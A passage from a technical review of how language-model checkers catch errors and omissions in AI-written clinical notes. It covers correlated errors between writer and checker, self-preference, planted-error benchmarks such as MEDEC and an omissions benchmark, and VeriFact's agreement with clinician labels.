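Here c_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer, and c_exp is the probability expected from independent models with the same accuracies. A similarity of 0 means the two models agree no more often than independent models would. Among 130 models, those from different developers were more similar the more accurate they were. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty probably does not explain the trend. A more accurate checker can still reduce the number of errors that both writer and checker miss, because it makes fewer errors overall, but the reduction will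 be smaller than its accuracy suggests.

A checker from a different developer may still miss the same errors as the writer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between Gemini models. Between leading models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, the correlation was only 0.07. If two judges each missed 20% of errors, the share of errors that both missed would be about 10.7% at a correlation of 0.42 and about 5.1% at 0.07. The 13% in the worked example corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. An open-weight checker may miss more than 20% of errors on its own, which could cancel the benefit of the lower correlation.

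*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to a Gemma model's than to a smaller Qwen model's. Replacing a single judge with a two-stage check gained 10.0 points where the two models' errors overlapped least and 3.0 points where they overlapped most. The experiment compared only six setups, however. In an audit of commercial scribes, adding a second model family had only a small effect.

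Asking the same model again helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models made rough numerical estimates, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. Even at 0.591, thirty answers contain only about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

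Majority voting can discard the one correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. A clinical service could instead flag every claim on which its checkers disagree, though this would produce more false alarms.

A human checker may be less likely than a second model to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a comparison on 2,133 written medical cases in which models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from each other's.

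### Two checkers on the same clinical claims

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) measured the overlap on clinical text in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against retrieved guideline passages. The researchers audited all 606 flags, including repeated flags on the same claim, and classed 284 as real errors and 235 as false alarms. The rest involved claims based on other sources or other guideline editions. GPT-5.4 then used the same passages to judge the flagged claims and a sample of 300 accepted ones.

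GPT-5.4 repeated 113 of GPT-4.1-mini's 235 false alarms (48%). It disputed only 11 of the 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted. An internist judged eight of those 11 claims to be correct, so GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate on accepted claims was about 3%. Some of the overlap may come from the shared passages rather than from similarities between the models.

Similarly, GPT-5.4 rejected 82% of the real errors that GPT-4.1-mini had caught, but probably only about a third of those that GPT-4.1-mini had missed. To estimate the second figure, the internist reviewed 100 of the 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, without seeing either model's verdict. Five were wrong, and GPT-5.4 had rejected three of them. However, the review included all 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 had rejected and only 89 of the 289 that both models had accepted. After correction for that imbalance, the 300 claims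 probably contained nine or ten errors, including the three that GPT-5.4 caught. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but the formula does predict a much lower detection rate on errors that another checker has missed.

Disagreement was still a useful warning. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong (27%), compared with two of the 89 undisputed ones (2%).

Masimov and colleagues also reported that a single run caught 36% to 41% of the known errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Each run started with a newly written answer, so a run may have failed to flag an error because its answer did not contain it. The increase is therefore not good evidence for repeating a check on the same answer.

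### Self-preference

A checker can miss errors because of self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text, which makes it more lenient towards wording or reasoning that resembles its own. This differs from a shared mistake, where the checker reaches the same wrong conclusion as the writer and would accept it from any writer. Having another model reword the draft might reduce self-preference, but it would not correct a shared mistake.

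Many reports of biased judging do not separate favoritism toward similar models from shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although their true accuracies on a multiple-choice version were 41% and 51%. Shared mistakes alone could produce this result because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a judge without an answer key marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer itself.

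*CLExEval* (2026), a study of clinical reasoning, compared the score a model gave its own answers with the average score other models gave them. GPT-4o-mini gave its own answers 0.907, while the other models gave them 0.856. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a specialised medical model, gave its own answers 0.882, while the others gave them 0.786. These gaps could reflect generous marking in general rather than favouritism towards a model's own answers, and GPT-4o-mini also passed nearly half of the answers that experts agreed had failed.

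In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged all six models' wrong answers without being told which model wrote them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how easily each writer's errors passed, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. Favouritism based on the writer's name can't explain this, but a preference for familiar wording or a repeated misreading could. Repeated misreading probably explains much of the effect, because when the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers matched or were compatible with the original error. The rates may be quite different for text notes.

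### Errors in a shared source

If a patient says she takes hydroxyzine for itching, speech-recognition software might transcribe this as "hydralazine", a blood-pressure drug, and the writer model might copy the wrong name into the note. Even a perfect checker would approve the note if it compared it only with the transcript. The same happens if a patient's record contains an old, mistaken diagnosis of asthma and the discharge summary repeats it.

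For these errors, t(x) is 1 for every checker that relies only on that source, however much the checkers differ. Suppose 10% of the false statements in a set of drafts come from the source, and 13% of the rest get past both of two checkers. Together, the checkers miss 21.7% of the false statements, and adding checkers that rely only on the same source cannot reduce that below 10%. Studies that use the transcript or record as their reference, including that of Asgari and colleagues, do not count these errors in their error rates.

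A checker needs other evidence to find these errors, such as the audio recording, the pharmacy's list of dispensed drugs or the patient's own confirmation. General medical knowledge can also help, since hydralazine is an odd treatment for itching. But a checker told to judge only whether the source supports the draft, like the first check in AgenticSum, would have to ignore that clue.

Two checkers can also miss the same error because they rely on the same faulty selection from a correct source. In the apixaban example, if the search step returns only the admission note, every checker that reads the results will accept the old dose of 5 mg. Guidelines can cause similar problems when a new edition replaces an old one. In the cardiology study, 37 of the 606 flags concerned claims that followed a different edition from the one in the database. If the database had held an old edition, a checker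 could have accepted outdated advice.

### Can a model check its own draft?

Some systems, such as VeriFact, use the same model to write and to check. The argument for this is that checking is easier than writing. To write a discharge summary, a model must select and combine facts from a long record, but to check one sentence it may need only a few lines of that record. The checking prompt may also direct the model to details it overlooked while writing.

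However, an easier task does not make the errors independent. Suppose checking halves both miss probabilities in the worked example, to 2.5% for easy errors and 40% for hard ones. The model would then miss 10% of errors spread evenly across all the points, but 32.5% of the errors it made as the writer.

In the image experiments, models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average. When models used their own verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and accepted at the end. Image questions are an unfavourable test because the checker has to interpret the same picture again, whereas checking a sentence in a clinical note may need only a simple comparison.

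Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrow question. The model identified the smallest visible difference between its answer and a rival answer, then examined only that detail in the image without seeing either answer. The result determined whether the original answer was kept. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had previously accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. In an equivalent check of the apixaban sentence, the model would look up the dose ordered in the ward note of 14 March without seeing the draft, and ordinary software would compare its reply with the draft's 5 mg.

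Hiding the draft may also stop the checker from following it. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which a model and a clinician each listed possible diagnoses. The model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first.

A model can check its own claims more effectively when it has information it lacked while writing. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 had written the answers from memory. When it later received the guideline passages, it rejected 82% of the false claims that GPT-4.1-mini had correctly flagged, though these were probably easier to catch than average because another checker had already caught them. A model that drafted a visit note from a transcript gets no new information from rereading that transcript.

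A self-check is most likely to work when the error was a slip the model would not usually repeat, or when the check includes new evidence or a narrower question. It is unlikely to help when the model consistently misreads the same passage. Better models may not solve this problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that as models improved, they became less effective at checking their own solutions and more effective at checking those of other model families.

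Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals count the cases in which a clinician and a model both fail, then compare the total with the number expected if their errors were independent. In their invented example, clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so both would err in 0.71% of cases if their errors were independent, but the audit finds 1.5%. A similar count would work for a writer and a checker. Clinicians may be less careful when a checker flags nothing, so hospitals would also need to repeat the audit with clinicians using the checker.

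An audit for shared errors needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if the errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, a writer and checker with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000, because smaller samples leave too much uncertainty about the overlap.

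## Experiments with planted errors and removed facts

Counting natural errors is slow because they are rare and someone has to find each one before anyone can tell whether a checker missed it. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting errors themselves. They take a text they trust, change one fact and record the change, so they know what the checker should find. Because the two versions differ in only one place, nothing else about the text can explain a difference in the checker's verdicts.

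In the invented knee consultation, an experimenter could change "left knee" to "right knee" in a correct note. Deleting the penicillin reaction from the note would create an omission. Deleting it from the transcript instead would leave the note's line about penicillin unsupported.

Experimenters know for certain only what they changed in the text. A doctor may not consider the change an error, and a planted error may be easier or harder to notice than the errors models make when they write clinical text.

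### Wrong statements in clinical texts

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,848 clinical texts that each contain one error or none. Annotators made most of them from medical board exam questions by writing either the right answer or a wrong one into the patient's story. The other 488 are real notes from three University of Washington hospital systems. Medical students planted an error in half of these notes, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. The errors concern diagnoses, management, treatments, drugs and the organisms that cause infections. In one text, a 23-year-old man collapses while pitching in a baseball game and is diagnosed with aortic stenosis, although his examination points to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy.

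In MEDEC, the checker receives only the text, with no transcript or record. MEDEC therefore tests whether a model can recognise a medically wrong statement, not whether it can compare a draft with its source. A note that named the wrong knee would look fine unless another sentence mentioned the correct knee. MEDEC also contains no errors of omission.

In the original experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, correctly judging whether a text contained an error in 70.2% of the 925 test texts. Always answering "error" would have scored 51.3%. Two doctors reviewed part of the test set and scored 79.6% and 71.6%. They agreed on whether there was an error in only 69.0% of the 242 texts they both reviewed, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025).

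Some of that disagreement may reflect debatable answers rather than careless reading. In one text, a 50-year-old woman with fatigue, stomach pain and a low blood count has a test for hidden blood in her stool. The answer key counts this as an error and gives referral for endoscopy as the correct step. One doctor marked the text correct, and the other objected to the lack of follow-up after an old cervical biopsy.

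Accuracy also hides large differences in how models fail. The published accuracies and detection rates by error type are enough to work out each model's false-alarm rate:

| | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original prompt | 70.2% | 63% | 22% |
| o1-preview, original prompt | 67.5% | 95% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1, ten similar examples in the prompt | 72.9% | 67% | 21% |
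| GPT-5, ten similar examples in the prompt | 74.1% | 95% | 48% |

For the experiments in the last two rows, Ahmed and colleagues added to each prompt the ten training texts most similar to the test text. GPT-5 is slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1, but it wrongly flags almost half of the correct texts. Half of the test texts contain an error, so about two-thirds of GPT-5's flags are right. If only 5% of texts contained an error, about one in eleven of its flags would be right, compared with one in seven for GPT-4.1.

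Later studies raised accuracy further. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of a model to judge each text and a third to resolve disagreements. With the Chinese model Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 77.0%.

Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, used GEPA, a program that improves prompts. GEPA runs a prompt on training texts, and a second model rewrites the prompt after reading the mistakes alongside the right answers. GEPA then keeps any version that does best on at least one validation text. The resulting prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.9% to 78.5%, between the scores of the two doctors. On the hospital notes, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 72.9%, although GEPA had used only the exam texts.

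Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The best prompt told GPT-5 to be conservative and not to treat acceptable variations in practice as errors. Detection rates fell slightly.

Myles and colleagues described their result as the best so far on MEDEC. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues reported in *Overview of the MEDIQA-CORR 2024 Shared Task* (2024) that one team had scored higher, 86.5%, in a competition on the same texts. However, that team had used the exam questions from which most of the test texts came, and the organisers thought this had probably leaked answers. The next best team scored 73.7%.

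The exam questions are public, so models may also have seen the answers in training. o1-preview scored 73% on the exam texts and 58% on the private hospital notes, which is consistent with memorisation. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on the hospital notes (75%) than on the exam texts (67.5%), so memorisation can't explain all the differences.

### Facts removed from the transcript

*Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (BN, Shing and colleagues, 2025) tested whether success on planted errors predicts success on natural ones. It used ACI-Bench, a public set of simulated consultations and notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each note into facts and picked several, and a model then rewrote the transcript to remove every mention of them. If one of those facts was that the patient had knee pain, the edited transcript no longer mentioned the knee. Medical scribes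 checked all 570 edited transcripts and corrected 428 lines. The notes stayed the same, so removing N facts from a transcript should leave N unsupported claims in its note, and the researchers named the dataset Leave-N-out for this reason.

For comparison, they had four language models write summaries of consultations, using prompts of varying complexity. Clinical scribes then marked the statements that were hallucinations, inferences or misunderstandings. The researchers measured how closely each checker's output followed the number of errors in a text, using a correlation in which 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

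| Checker | Removed facts | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE, an existing measure of factual consistency | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| AlignScore | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| One prompt asking for the number of errors | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| One prompt asking for a list of errors | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Facts listed from both texts, then matched by a language model | 0.43 | 0.36 |

FENICE had the highest correlation on the removed facts but was little use on natural errors. BN and colleagues concluded that a method's performance on planted errors does not reliably predict its performance on natural ones. They suggested that FENICE was responding to the heavy rewriting of the transcripts, which natural errors do not involve. The method that listed facts from both texts kept most of its correlation on natural errors, so planted errors can still be useful for developing a checker. But even a correlation of 0.36 leaves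 most of the variation between texts unexplained.

Two differences between the sets complicate the comparison. The natural error counts include inferences and misunderstandings as well as invented facts. The original ACI-Bench notes also contain mistakes, so an edited pair can have more than N errors.

To the researchers' surprise, the language model did better when it compared the note's facts with a list of facts from the transcript than when it compared them with the full transcript. It scored 0.43 on removed facts and 0.36 on natural errors with the list, compared with 0.22 and 0.16 with the full transcript. The researchers suspected that the list helped the model focus on specific inconsistencies.

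### A benchmark for omissions

To test whether a checker catches omissions, researchers need notes that were complete before they removed anything. The clinician-written notes in public consultation datasets are not reliable enough to use as an answer key. Fox and colleagues compared 98 of these notes, from PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, with the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies each in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

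For an August 2026 benchmark, researchers built the answer key from the consultation transcripts. A language model listed the facts that each transcript established, and three critic models checked the list. The researchers tested the listing step on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts on their own lists. They used the lists from the transcripts to repair the clinicians' notes, then removed, added or altered one fact in each repaired note. This produced 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with an added or altered fact.

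Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes often repeat information. About a third of the facts in the repaired notes appeared more than once. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed verification. The others failed mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers therefore also included partial removals. The main evaluation used 495 pairs, of which 293 had omissions. In 150 of these the fact was completely gone, in 86 a fragment remained, and in 57 the note still stated the fact somewhere else.

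They tested eight simple critic designs that covered every combination of three choices. The critic checked either whether the transcript supported the note or also whether anything important was missing. It answered either yes or no or with a score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran it either once or eight times and combined the answers. The measure in the first two columns is paired discrimination, where 0.5 is chance, and the last two columns show how the critics did on single notes:

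| Critic design | Added or altered facts | Omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, one run | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, yes/no, eight runs | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, one run | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight runs | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
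| Support only, score, one run | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only, score, eight runs | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, one run | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight runs | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design detected added or altered facts much better (0.79 to 0.94) than omissions (0.50 to 0.63). The support-only critics unsurprisingly scored low on omissions, but critics that also had to look for missing information did only slightly better. None of the eight designs was usable on single notes. The yes/no critics that checked for completeness flagged about 40% of notes with omissions, but also almost a third of complete notes.

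Fox and colleagues also tested their best design on outside data, using 300 MEDEC texts. Its paired discrimination was 0.827, so its ability to detect wrong statements did not depend on their own planted errors. They had no similar outside check for omissions.

### Rewording, voting and prompt optimisation

The table also shows that the usual improvements help little. Asking about completeness raised paired discrimination on omissions by an average of 0.052. Asking for a score instead of yes or no added 0.053, and running the critic eight times added 0.036. The scored critics raised fewer false alarms mainly because they flagged fewer notes overall.

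Changing the prompt's wording made little difference either. The prompt for the critic used at the authors' company includes a line stating that omissions are not errors. Paired discrimination was 0.518 with that line and 0.505 without it. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised it to 0.556. With that instruction, the critic flagged 25.6% of notes with omissions, up from 16.4% with the original wording, and still flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

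Fox and colleagues then tried GEPA, the program that had worked well on MEDEC. In their main test, it rewrote the prompts for the best of the eight critics and for a critic that checked facts individually. The fact-checking prompt improved by 5.2 points on the notes used to choose between versions, but scored 2.3 points below the original on unseen notes. The prompt for the best of the eight critics gained only 0.004 in paired discrimination on unseen notes, far less than the normal variation between runs.

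GEPA's success on MEDEC is consistent with this. A model that flags too many correct texts can become much more accurate by flagging less readily, as GPT-5 did. But the critics could barely tell notes with omissions from complete ones, so making them flag more or less readily only traded missed errors for false alarms, or the reverse.

DeLucia and colleagues (2026) found much the same when language models judged whether medical chatbot answers were complete. As Fox and colleagues describe the study, the models performed at or slightly above chance, and better instructions changed how often they flagged answers but not how well they distinguished complete answers from incomplete ones. The study used a different clinical task but did not compare omissions with added errors.

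Omissions are probably harder to detect because they leave no words in the note for the critic to compare with the transcript. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu and colleagues had already observed this difficulty outside medicine. When they gave models an original document and an edited copy, the models found insertions with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5%, but their scores on deletions were 56.9% lower on average. Fu and colleagues attributed the difference to the models' attention mechanism, which cannot attend to a deleted passage. Placing a marker at each deletion recovered much of the loss, but this would not help a critic check a note, because placing the markers requires already knowing where the omissions are.

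### Checking facts one by one

Fox and colleagues got better results by turning the search for missing information into a series of searches for specific facts. Schumacher and colleagues had used this idea in *MED-OMIT* (2023) to measure omissions in medical summaries. In the new version, the checker works through four steps:

1. A language model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It finds about 39 per consultation.
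2. A second call removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support. It grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral, before anyone has checked the note.
3. The checker looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is fully present, partly present or absent. It takes a second look at facts it could not find.
4. The checker flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

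For the knee consultation, the list would include the side and duration of the pain, the ibuprofen, the swelling, the referral and the rash after penicillin. The checker would probably grade the penicillin reaction as critical. In the third step, it only has to decide whether the note mentions a reaction to penicillin, rather than whether anything is missing from the note.

This method flagged 72 of the 293 notes with an omission (24.6%) and 3 of the 112 complete notes (2.7%). It caught 39.7% of the omissions that the benchmark graded as critical. Each flag includes the missing fact, so a clinician can check it without rereading the whole transcript.

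The list of facts alone explains only part of the improvement. On held-out notes, an ordinary critic's paired discrimination on omissions was 0.570, and adding the list to its prompt raised this to 0.634. A simpler version of the checker, which gave a separate verdict on each fact but did not grade importance, reached 0.786. The separate verdicts therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

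The last step, combining the verdicts, also affects how many omissions are caught. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes the share of facts present in a note, which averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1% on the set-aside notes, a threshold on this share caught 7.6% of omissions. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% from the same verdicts.

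The researchers devised this rule after seeing those results, so it may fit those notes better than others. However, it caught 27.8% of the 162 omissions they had not used to devise it.

The rule also depends on how the facts are graded. If the checker also flagged missing supporting facts, it would catch 59.0% of the omissions but flag 35.7% of complete notes, because good notes often leave such facts out. When a physician regraded ten facts that had led the checker to flag notes, without seeing its grades, he rated one as critical. He raised the number to six after considering more of the context, and thought all ten were clinically important.

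### One prompt with room to reason

The second repair came from an earlier GEPA run. The winning prompt told the critic to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. At first the critic performed badly with this prompt, flagging 23.0% of notes with omissions and 21.9% of complete ones. The researchers had limited the critics to short answers and switched off reasoning, the intermediate text a model can write before it answers, so this critic had no room to write the list.

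The same prompt worked much better with reasoning switched on. The model gave most complete notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs. This caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 58.9% of the critical omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

| | Best of the eight simple critics | Fact-by-fact checker | Optimised prompt with reasoning |
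|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 8.3% | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 6.5% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.634 | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Paired discrimination, added or altered facts | 0.939 | 0.661 | 0.978 |

The optimised prompt costs about $0.05 per run, whereas the fact-by-fact checker costs $0.45 per note when there is one note per consultation. But the optimised prompt returns only a score, so the clinician has to find the missing fact. Its threshold is also hard to adjust, because most of the notes it caught had scored 9. Lowering the threshold by one point reduced detection to 14.3%, with 0.9% false alarms.

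The fact-by-fact checker is weak at detecting added and altered facts because it checks only whether facts from the transcript appear in the output. Adding an invented 400 mg dose would not remove any of those facts. A service that used this checker would need another one for unsupported claims, much as *CARE* uses separate detectors for the two kinds of error.

### When the fact appears elsewhere in the note

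Neither repair works when the removed fact still appears elsewhere in the note. The fact-by-fact checker caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind. The optimised prompt caught four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate. By comparison, it caught 53.3% of the complete removals.

Suppose penicillin has been removed from a note's allergy section, but the plan still says "avoid penicillin, previous rash". A checker searching the note for the penicillin reaction will find it in the plan and mark the fact as present. That is correct in a sense, but a doctor who looks only at the allergy section will miss the reaction.

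A clinician could reasonably argue that such a note is not missing anything. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of 61 such pairs across the whole benchmark, the remaining statement was under a different heading from the removed one. A reader would therefore have to go through the whole note to be sure of finding it. The information is misplaced more than missing, and how much that matters depends on the fact. Leaving an allergy out of the allergy section could be dangerous, while recording a symptom only in the assessment may do no harm. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they did not test this.

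With these 57 cases excluded, the fact-by-fact checker caught 31% of omissions and the optimised prompt caught 44%.

### How well the result holds up

The most important limitation is that the eight simple critics ran without reasoning, a setting the authors chose to match what they considered realistic limits on cost and speed. When they switched reasoning on for one of these critics, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670. That closed about half of the gap to the simpler fact-by-fact checker, which scored 0.786 on the same notes. Giving the critic both reasoning and the list of facts raised its score to 0.699. A different prompt, which the authors wrote by hand to find omissions, hardly improved.

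These results support the authors' view that checking facts separately has a benefit beyond that of extra reasoning, but they also show that the main table understates what a simple critic can do. With reasoning, the plain critic ranked notes as well as the optimised prompt did (0.670 against 0.669). The authors did not test whether the plain critic with reasoning would also give complete notes a perfect score, the property that made the optimised prompt usable on single notes. The GEPA runs have the same limitation, because every candidate prompt had to work without reasoning.

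Reasoning also helps critics find wrong statements. In *MedRECT* (2025), a benchmark of errors in Japanese and English clinical texts, Qwen3-32B picked out the wrong sentence 72.5% of the time with reasoning and 48.0% without. In the Fox experiments, reasoning improved performance on added and altered facts too, so the difference between the two kinds of error did not shrink, but only 20 pairs in that comparison had added or altered facts.

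The main results come from one GPT model, but the choice of model matters. With a Gemini model, two of the simple designs still did much better on added or altered facts (0.951 and 0.961) than on omissions (0.551 and 0.683). But the better of the two was useful for flagging individual notes, catching about 20% of omissions with false-alarm rates of 0.9% to 3.6%. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the fact-by-fact checker with Gemini caught 22.1% of omissions and the simple critic caught 16.5%, a modest advantage for a much more complicated system.

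The authors accept that their claim about single notes applies only to the GPT model. They add that users cannot switch off reasoning in the Gemini model, so its better results may come from reasoning rather than from the model family.

Another concern is that the fact-by-fact checker closely resembles the method used to build the benchmark. In both cases, a model lists the facts in a transcript and another step looks for them in the note, and the same model made the lists for both. The checker may therefore do well partly because it applies the same standard as the benchmark for what a note should contain.

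The authors answer this in three ways. They built a cruder fact-by-fact checker, with different prompts and a different model for listing facts, and it separated the pairs about as well as the original. They also cite the 646 of 650 facts recovered from consultations they had written. Finally, a physician who didn't know which system had given which verdict reviewed ten notes on which the fact-by-fact checker and the best simple critic disagreed, and sided with the fact-by-fact checker every time.

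The cruder checker's results are good evidence that the finding does not depend on particular prompts. But that checker also treats the transcript's facts as the standard, so it does not settle what counts as an omission. The physician was Fox, the lead author, and ten notes are a small sample. No outside clinician has judged whether the benchmark's omissions would count as documentation failures. A comparison with human reviewers would help. In an earlier experiment, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors, but they were reviewing draft replies to patients rather than visit notes.

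The authors also have a commercial interest. They work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, and they designed the checker they recommend. They have published the note pairs, prompts and verdicts so that others can repeat the analysis. They also reported poor results for the critic their company uses, which was close to chance on omissions. DeLucia and colleagues and *AbsenceBench* support the finding that ordinary critics miss omissions, but the evidence for the two repairs' detection rates still comes mainly from the authors' own work.

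### From planted omissions to real notes

Fox and colleagues also ran both repairs on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes in their companion audit. The audit had found omissions in 87 of these notes and no errors in the other 174. With the same rules as before, the results changed considerably:

| | Planted omissions flagged | False alarms on complete notes | Real omissions flagged | Flags on notes with no known error |
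|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-by-fact checker | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Optimised prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Each planted note was missing only one fact, while real notes leave out many small details. The fact-by-fact checker found an average of 2.0 facts missing from each real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. Some flags in the last column may also be correct, because the audit may have missed omissions that the checkers found.

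The optimised prompt became usable again after the researchers reset its threshold on the real notes. It then caught 32.2% of notes with known omissions and flagged 5.2% of the others. They did not reset the threshold for the fact-by-fact checker, so no setting has been shown to keep its false-alarm rate below 10% on real notes. A hospital could not adopt the benchmark thresholds and would need to choose new ones using its own notes, labelled by clinicians.

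The fact-by-fact checker flagged only 45 of the 87 notes with known omissions, but in 34 of those 45 it identified the same missing fact as the audit. The researchers matched the facts by comparing words rather than asking a clinician, so the count of 34 is approximate.

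## Comparisons with clinicians' labels on real model output

When a checker is tested on mistakes a writer model made itself, clinicians label the errors, so the checker's score depends partly on how well the clinicians find them. In the most labor-intensive of these studies, clinicians readily agreed on which statements were correct but rarely on which were wrong.

### How VeriFact checks a hospital summary

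Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, described a claim-by-claim checker that splits the patient's notes as well as the draft. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, turns every note into short factual statements, and the system stores these in a database with the type and date of the note. For each claim in the draft, VeriFact searches the database by meaning and by shared words, and a smaller model ranks the results by relevance. Llama then reads up to 50 of the stored facts and gives the claim one of three labels, with a reason:

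- "Supported" means that the notes fully support the claim.
- "Not supported" means that the notes contradict the claim or support only part of it.
- "Not addressed" means that the notes do not mention it.

In one example, a model-written summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for intubating a 77-year-old man. VeriFact found nursing notes stating that staff had intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube shortly afterwards, so it labelled the claim "not supported".

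VeriFact's verdict can depend on the order in which it receives the facts. Another patient had taken Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of his methadone, and his doctors mainly attributed his altered mental state to an infection. VeriFact rejected the claim that the Ambien was responsible when the facts were in order of relevance, but accepted it when the same facts were in chronological order, with the Ambien note last.

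### Three labels for every statement

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 100 patients from MIMIC-III. For each patient, they took the physician's account of the hospital stay and had Llama write another from the notes. They split both accounts twice, once into sentences and once into single claims, which gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement, using a searchable copy of the notes and without knowing whether the physician or Llama had written the text. This took 1,618 hours, or almost two and a half minutes per label.

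The majority label became the reference. For 478 statements the three clinicians chose three different labels, and other clinicians settled the matter. The results for VeriFact's best settings were:

| | Agreement between two clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written text, single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Model-written text, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Physician-written text, single claims | 73.3% | 64.9% |
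| Physician-written text, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) cites 93.2% from the later article in *NEJM AI*. To match that article, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released an updated dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, with 13,070 statements.

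### What 92.7% agreement means

On single claims, VeriFact and the clinicians perform equally well. The preprint suggests that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but it compares VeriFact's 92.7% on sentences with the highest agreement between clinicians on single claims, 88.5%.

On sentences, VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians' majority vote was eight points higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another. This comparison favours VeriFact, because a majority vote of three usually contains fewer errors than one person's labels and is therefore easier to match.

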